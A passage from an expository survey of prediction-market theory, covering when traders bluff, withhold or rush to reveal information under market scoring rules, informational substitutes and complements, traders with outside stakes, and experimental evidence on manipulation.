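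Their proof needs a two-part *distinguishability condition*. A trader's signal must always change the forecast, whether or not anyone knows the other signals. Different sets of signals must also lead to different forecasts, whatever people believe about the remaining trader's signal, so that others can work out an honest trader's information from the price. The product launch satisfies both.

Gao and colleagues show that silence is Alice's only possible first move in an equilibrium of the Alice-Bob-Alice game. They suppose that some other first move is part of an equilibrium, and that Alice unexpectedly stays silent instead. Bob may draw any conclusion from her silence. If it is wrong, he trades worse than he would have if he had understood her, and she gains what he loses. Silence therefore earns her at least the profit she would make if Bob knew that it meant nothing, which is more than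 any other strategy can earn her in equilibrium.

To show that silence is an equilibrium, they also have to specify how Bob would respond if Alice did trade. They have him take the odds implied by her price and adjust them by the strength of his own evidence, but never go beyond what some signal of hers could justify. Given this response, Alice does best by leaving the price at the prior.

In the product launch, if Bob trusted Alice completely, she could expect to make 0.455 by bluffing when the design is not ready. In equilibrium he doesn't trust her completely, and she makes 0.134 in that situation by waiting. Sami was right that bluffing would often be profitable against traders who expect honesty. But if traders have independent signals and reason correctly about one another, the operator should worry more about traders withholding information than about bluffing.

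With more than two traders, the order of their last turns determines when each can reveal their information. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol take three turns each, in that order. Carol trades last, so she reveals nothing until Bob has finished, and Bob reveals nothing until Alice has finished. Alice may reveal her information at any time up to her last turn, the seventh trade, but has no reason to do so sooner. In the worst equilibrium, the price therefore contains no information for the first six trades and all of it after nine. The closing forecast is as good as if everyone had been honest from the start, so the delay harms those who need a forecast earlier. Gao and colleagues expect much the same if traders choose their own timing, though the details would depend on how the market handles simultaneous trades.

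Their approach also shows what was wrong with the coin-flip bluff of 2007, in which Alice could only trade honestly or pretend to have heads. With fair coins, the bluff earned her an expected 0.288. If she may also leave the price at 1/4, she can expect 0.347. The bluff violates the consistency condition because it leaves the price at 1/2, when the real chance of two heads, given that Alice sometimes fakes, is 3/8. Bob earns an average of 0.021 for correcting this. The other 0.038 of the difference arises because Bob can still learn something about Alice's coin from her trade, even though it is unreliable.

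The coin game fails the distinguishability condition because Alice's coin doesn't affect the forecast if Bob has tails. The 2013 theorem therefore doesn't apply, and this comparison rests on a direct calculation. But the response that Gao and colleagues construct for Bob still works here. If he has heads and Alice moves the price to r, he moves it to 3r/(1 + 2r). Her expected profit is then highest at r = 1/4, whether she has heads or tails. If she moves the price to 1/2, he moves it to 3/4, as in the 2007 bluff, and her expected profit is again 0.288.

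Gao and colleagues made less progress with signals that are neither independent nor conditionally independent, which probably include most real ones. They studied the Alice-Bob-Alice game with only two possible signals for Alice, and showed that in any equilibrium she trades honestly, stays silent, or follows one particular mixture. In the mixture, she always moves the price to a certain value if she has one signal, and with the other she sometimes moves it there and sometimes trades honestly. The coin-flip bluff has the same pattern, but here the price satisfies the consistency condition. They conjectured that one of the three is always an equilibrium but did not prove it.

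They did find an example of this kind in which honesty is an equilibrium, but its signals are very close to conditionally independent. If the event happens, the chance that Alice and Bob both have the signal that favours it is 0.444, compared with 0.432 under exact conditional independence. The example shows that honesty can still be an equilibrium when signals depart slightly from conditional independence, but it gives little idea of how large the departure can be.

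## 2011 to 2026: a general condition, traders with outside stakes, and tests with people

The results up to 2013 mostly concerned independent or conditionally independent signals. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) replaced these two cases with a more general condition, which depends on how much a piece of information is worth to someone who already has another.

### When to rush and when to wait

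Economists call two goods substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Chen and Waggoner apply this idea to information. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading is worth less if they have already looked at the sky. The dew point is worth more if they also know the temperature, because rain is likely when the two are close together.

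In a prediction market, the value V(A) of a signal A is the expected score of a forecast based on it. Suppose Alice has revealed A′, which may be all of her signal, none of it or something in between. By adding his own signal B, Bob expects to earn

V(A′ and B) − V(A′).

In the Alice-Bob-Alice game, Alice wants to leave Bob as little to gain as possible. The signals are *strong substitutes* if full disclosure leaves Bob no more to gain than any partial disclosure would. They are *strong complements* if each thing Alice reveals makes Bob's signal more valuable. "Strong" means the condition also covers partial and randomised disclosure.

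By this definition, the conditionally independent signals that are each right 80% of the time are substitutes, and the signals in the product launch example, where Alice knows about the design and Bob knows about the factory, are complements.

Many signals mix information that a trader should reveal early with information she should withhold. Suppose the launch market also covers an unrelated question with even odds, and both traders already know the answer to it. (This example is not in the paper, but the figures follow from the LMSR formula.) Bob now expects to make 0.785 if Alice stays silent, 0.143 if she reveals everything, and 0.092 if she reveals only the answer they both know. Alice should therefore trade on that answer before Bob does and withhold what she knows about the design.

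Chen and Waggoner prove four theorems about markets with any finite number of traders and trades. They assume that the market opens at the prior and that the signals meet a distinguishability condition similar to the one Gao and colleagues used.

If the signals are strong substitutes and every comparison is strict, every equilibrium is a rush, in which each trader reveals everything before the next newcomer's first turn. If they are not strong substitutes, some trading order has no such equilibrium. If they are strict strong complements, every equilibrium is a delay, in which each trader reveals nothing until everyone who finishes before her has had their last turn. If they are not strong complements, some combination of traders and trading order has no equilibrium with full delay.

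To prove the theorem about rushing, suppose Alice holds some information back until her next turn. By then the other traders have revealed more, so if the traders' information is substitutes, what she held back is worth less than it is now. She would do better to reveal it immediately and never trade again. The others' reactions can't hurt her, because she has already made her trade.

The argument for delay assumes that the other traders will keep trading sensibly after Alice unexpectedly stays silent, because her information will be worth more later if they reveal theirs in the meantime. The theorem therefore covers only perfect Bayesian equilibria, which rule out threats that a trader would not carry out.

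The proofs for complements seem to have a gap. The paper's final definition compares partial disclosure with full disclosure, but Alice's decision to stay silent depends on how partial disclosure compares with no disclosure. The theorem about delay holds under the stricter definition above, which is close to the one in earlier versions of the paper. The argument for its converse works if some partial disclosure would leave Bob with less than silence would, but signals can fail to be strong complements even when no partial disclosure has that effect.

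### What a different scoring rule can do

Whether signals are substitutes also depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, conditionally independent signals are strong substitutes and independent signals are strong complements, which agrees with the 2009 and 2013 results. Under the quadratic rule, another common proper scoring rule, a forecast r scores 2rᵢ − Σrⱼ² if outcome i occurs. Independent signals are complements under this rule too, but conditionally independent signals need not be substitutes.

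In Chen and Waggoner's counterexample, the event has a prior probability of 0.9 and each trader's signal is right 80% of the time. One unfavourable signal lowers the probability only to 0.69, but two lower it to 0.36. The paper's formulas give these expected profits for Bob:

| Scoring rule | Alice is silent | Alice is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| Quadratic | 0.030 | 0.038 |

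An operator who switched from the logarithmic rule to the quadratic one would give Alice a reason to wait.

Other rule changes have the opposite effect. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one fair coin, and the market forecasts whether at least one lands heads. The signals are independent, so Alice prefers to stay silent under the logarithmic rule. Chen and Waggoner consider a rule whose expected score is flat for forecasts up to 0.75, the prior, and rises linearly above that. Under this rule, Bob expects to make 1/8 if Alice is silent and only 1/16 if she is honest. In general, an operator who wants early trades should pay well for the first movements away from the opening price and less for later ones.

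But for some signals, no scoring rule works. If the event is that two fair coins match, seeing one coin doesn't help predict it. Under any rule, all the value comes from the second coin, so the signals can't be substitutes in any useful sense. Chen and Waggoner extend this to independent coins that land heads with any probability between 25% and 75%. Even when a suitable rule exists, the operator has to know how the traders' signals are related to choose it.

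### Finding the best partial disclosure

For signals that are neither substitutes nor complements, *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) treats Alice's first move as a computational problem. It starts from a simpler game, introduced by Kong and Schoenebeck in 2018, in which Alice announces in advance how she will disclose her signal, perhaps with some randomness, and has to keep to that plan. She can't bluff, because Bob knows the plan, and she only has to find the plan that leaves him the least profit.

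Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that this plan is also part of an equilibrium, up to an arbitrarily small error, in the real market, where Alice does not commit to a plan in advance. The proof extends the argument Gao and colleagues used for silence. If Bob expected a worse plan, Alice would gain by secretly switching to the best one, because he would misread her trade. In such an equilibrium, Alice makes about as much as she would if she had to publish her strategy.

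Finding the best plan is a problem in *Bayesian persuasion*, the study of how to disclose information to influence someone who will interpret it rationally. Anunrojwong and colleagues adapt methods from that field to approximate the best plan efficiently when either Alice has only a few possible signals, or Bob has only a few and the event has only a few outcomes. These methods work for the logarithmic rule. The researchers also give an exact method, which can test whether two signals are substitutes, complements or neither, but it requires a scoring rule whose expected score consists of straight segments, which excludes the LMSR. They leave the general case open.

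### Traders who care about the price itself

The traders discussed so far care only about their profits in the market. But organisations often use prediction markets to make decisions, and a trader may have a stake in the decision. Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (presented in 2011, with a journal version in 2014), give the example of a vaccine manufacturer that trades in a market on the severity of the coming flu season. If health officials order more vaccine when the market price is high, the manufacturer may gain from raising that price even if it loses money on its trades.

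In their model, Alice trades once and then Bob trades once, so neither can profit from a bluff inside the market. Any dishonesty comes from Alice's outside stake, a payment that rises with the final price. In one example the payment equals the final price, and Alice's honest forecast is 0.64 if her signal is favourable and 0.54 if it is unfavourable. If her signal is unfavourable and Bob trusts her, she can raise the price to 0.64, losing 0.021 in the market but gaining an expected 0.1 outside it. Bob therefore can't assume that a price of 0.64 means her signal was favourable.

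If Alice has a favourable signal, she can still convince Bob by overshooting. With an unfavourable signal, she would never go above 0.747, because she would lose more in the market than the 0.1 she could gain. So when she moves the price to 0.747, Bob can conclude that her signal is favourable. By the paper's formula, the overshoot costs her 0.028, and Bob's trust is worth 0.1 to her. Bob then moves the price to the correct value, and the final forecast contains everything the two of them know. Chen, Gao and colleagues compare this with Michael Spence's model of education, in which able workers get costly degrees that less able workers would not find worthwhile.

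Overshooting works only if Alice is willing to push the price at least as high with a favourable signal as with an unfavourable one. She always is when her signal and Bob's are independent. Convincing Bob that her signal is favourable is then worth the same to her whichever signal she has, and she expects to lose less by setting a high price if she thinks the event is likely.

With other signals, Alice may be unable to convince Bob that hers is favourable. In another of their examples, her signal makes a large difference to the forecast only when Bob's is favourable, and Bob's is nearly always favourable when hers is not. With the example's free parameter set to 0.01, their formulas imply that she would be willing to raise the price to about 0.66 with an unfavourable signal but only to 0.12 with a favourable one, so no price she is willing to set with a favourable signal can convince him.

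Bob may not trust Alice's price even when there is an equilibrium in which he could. In the first example, there is another equilibrium in which an Alice with an unfavourable signal sometimes or always moves the price to 0.64, so Bob discounts that price. Chen, Gao and colleagues think the smallest convincing overshoot is more plausible, since Bob has no good reason to suspect an unfavourable signal when moving the price that far would cost Alice more than she could gain.

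The result is worse if Bob knows only the probability that Alice has a stake. An Alice with a favourable signal and no stake trades honestly at 0.64, and an Alice with an unfavourable signal and a stake wants to imitate her. If the stake is large enough to make this worthwhile, no equilibrium reveals all the information, however unlikely she is to have one.

The theorem doesn't quantify the information lost, which may be tiny. In the example, favourable signals are nine times as common as unfavourable ones. If there is a 1% chance of a stake, a price of 0.64 still reflects a favourable signal about 99.9% of the time, even if every Alice with a stake and an unfavourable signal imitates an honest Alice with a favourable one. The problem becomes serious when stakes are common and hidden, which is a reason for operators to make traders disclose them.

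### Evidence from experiments and real markets

The most direct test of the theory of bluffing and withholding is Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. They ran laboratory markets with market scoring rules, varying how information was distributed and whether people traded in a fixed order. The markets with a fixed order were more accurate. Chen, Gao and colleagues report that the participants' information could be substitutes or complements, and that the experiment confirmed earlier predictions about strategic behaviour when the order was fixed. This supports the theory in the setting it was built for, but in most real markets people trade whenever they like.

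Chen, Gao and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested whether people with a stake in the price can distort it. Half the participants received a bonus that rose with the median price. Everyone knew that such traders existed, but not who they were. These traders tried to raise prices, but the others were willing to trade at lower ones, and the market stayed as accurate as before. This is a better outcome than the theory of hidden stakes might suggest, but the setting was different, since people traded directly with one another and the bonus depended on prices throughout the session. Before the 1999 Berlin state election, a party emailed its members to encourage them to buy its contracts, and this affected the price for a while.

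Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested price-pushing on a much larger scale. They randomly shocked the prices in 817 markets and could still detect the effects 60 days later, although these had partly faded. They did not test bluffing, which would have meant misleading people who trade on private information and then profiting by correcting their mistakes. The effects may have lasted because other traders took the false price seriously, as a bluffer would need them to, or just because nobody bothered to correct it.

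Some traders can influence the event itself. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) describes a market in which Alice and Bob trade once each and then vote, and the contract pays the average of their votes. Suppose Alice thinks Bob probably favours "yes" and expects him to trade. In an LMSR that opens at 0.5, she moves the price to 0.8 and votes yes. Bob then does best to move it to 1 and vote yes, whatever he thinks. By the LMSR formula, Alice makes 0.470 and Bob 0.223. If she had gone above 0.8, he would have made more by voting no and moving the price back to 0.5. The final price is a perfect forecast, but only because the traders arranged the outcome between them. If Bob probably won't trade, and votes honestly when he doesn't, Alice has to predict his vote, so her price becomes informative.

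A 2026 working paper from Stanford found signs of this kind of tampering in five-minute Bitcoin price contracts, where traders appeared to have moved the price of Bitcoin itself. They did not need to mislead anyone about their information, so theorems about bluffing are of little help here.

The theorems also don't apply directly to the largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, which use order books instead of an LMSR. Alice's profit there has to come from other traders, who may refuse to trade with her for the reasons Milgrom and Stokey gave. A bluffer also needs someone to take the other side when she reverses her position, whereas an LMSR always quotes a price. Chen and Waggoner expect similar results to hold in broader models of financial markets, but have not proved it.
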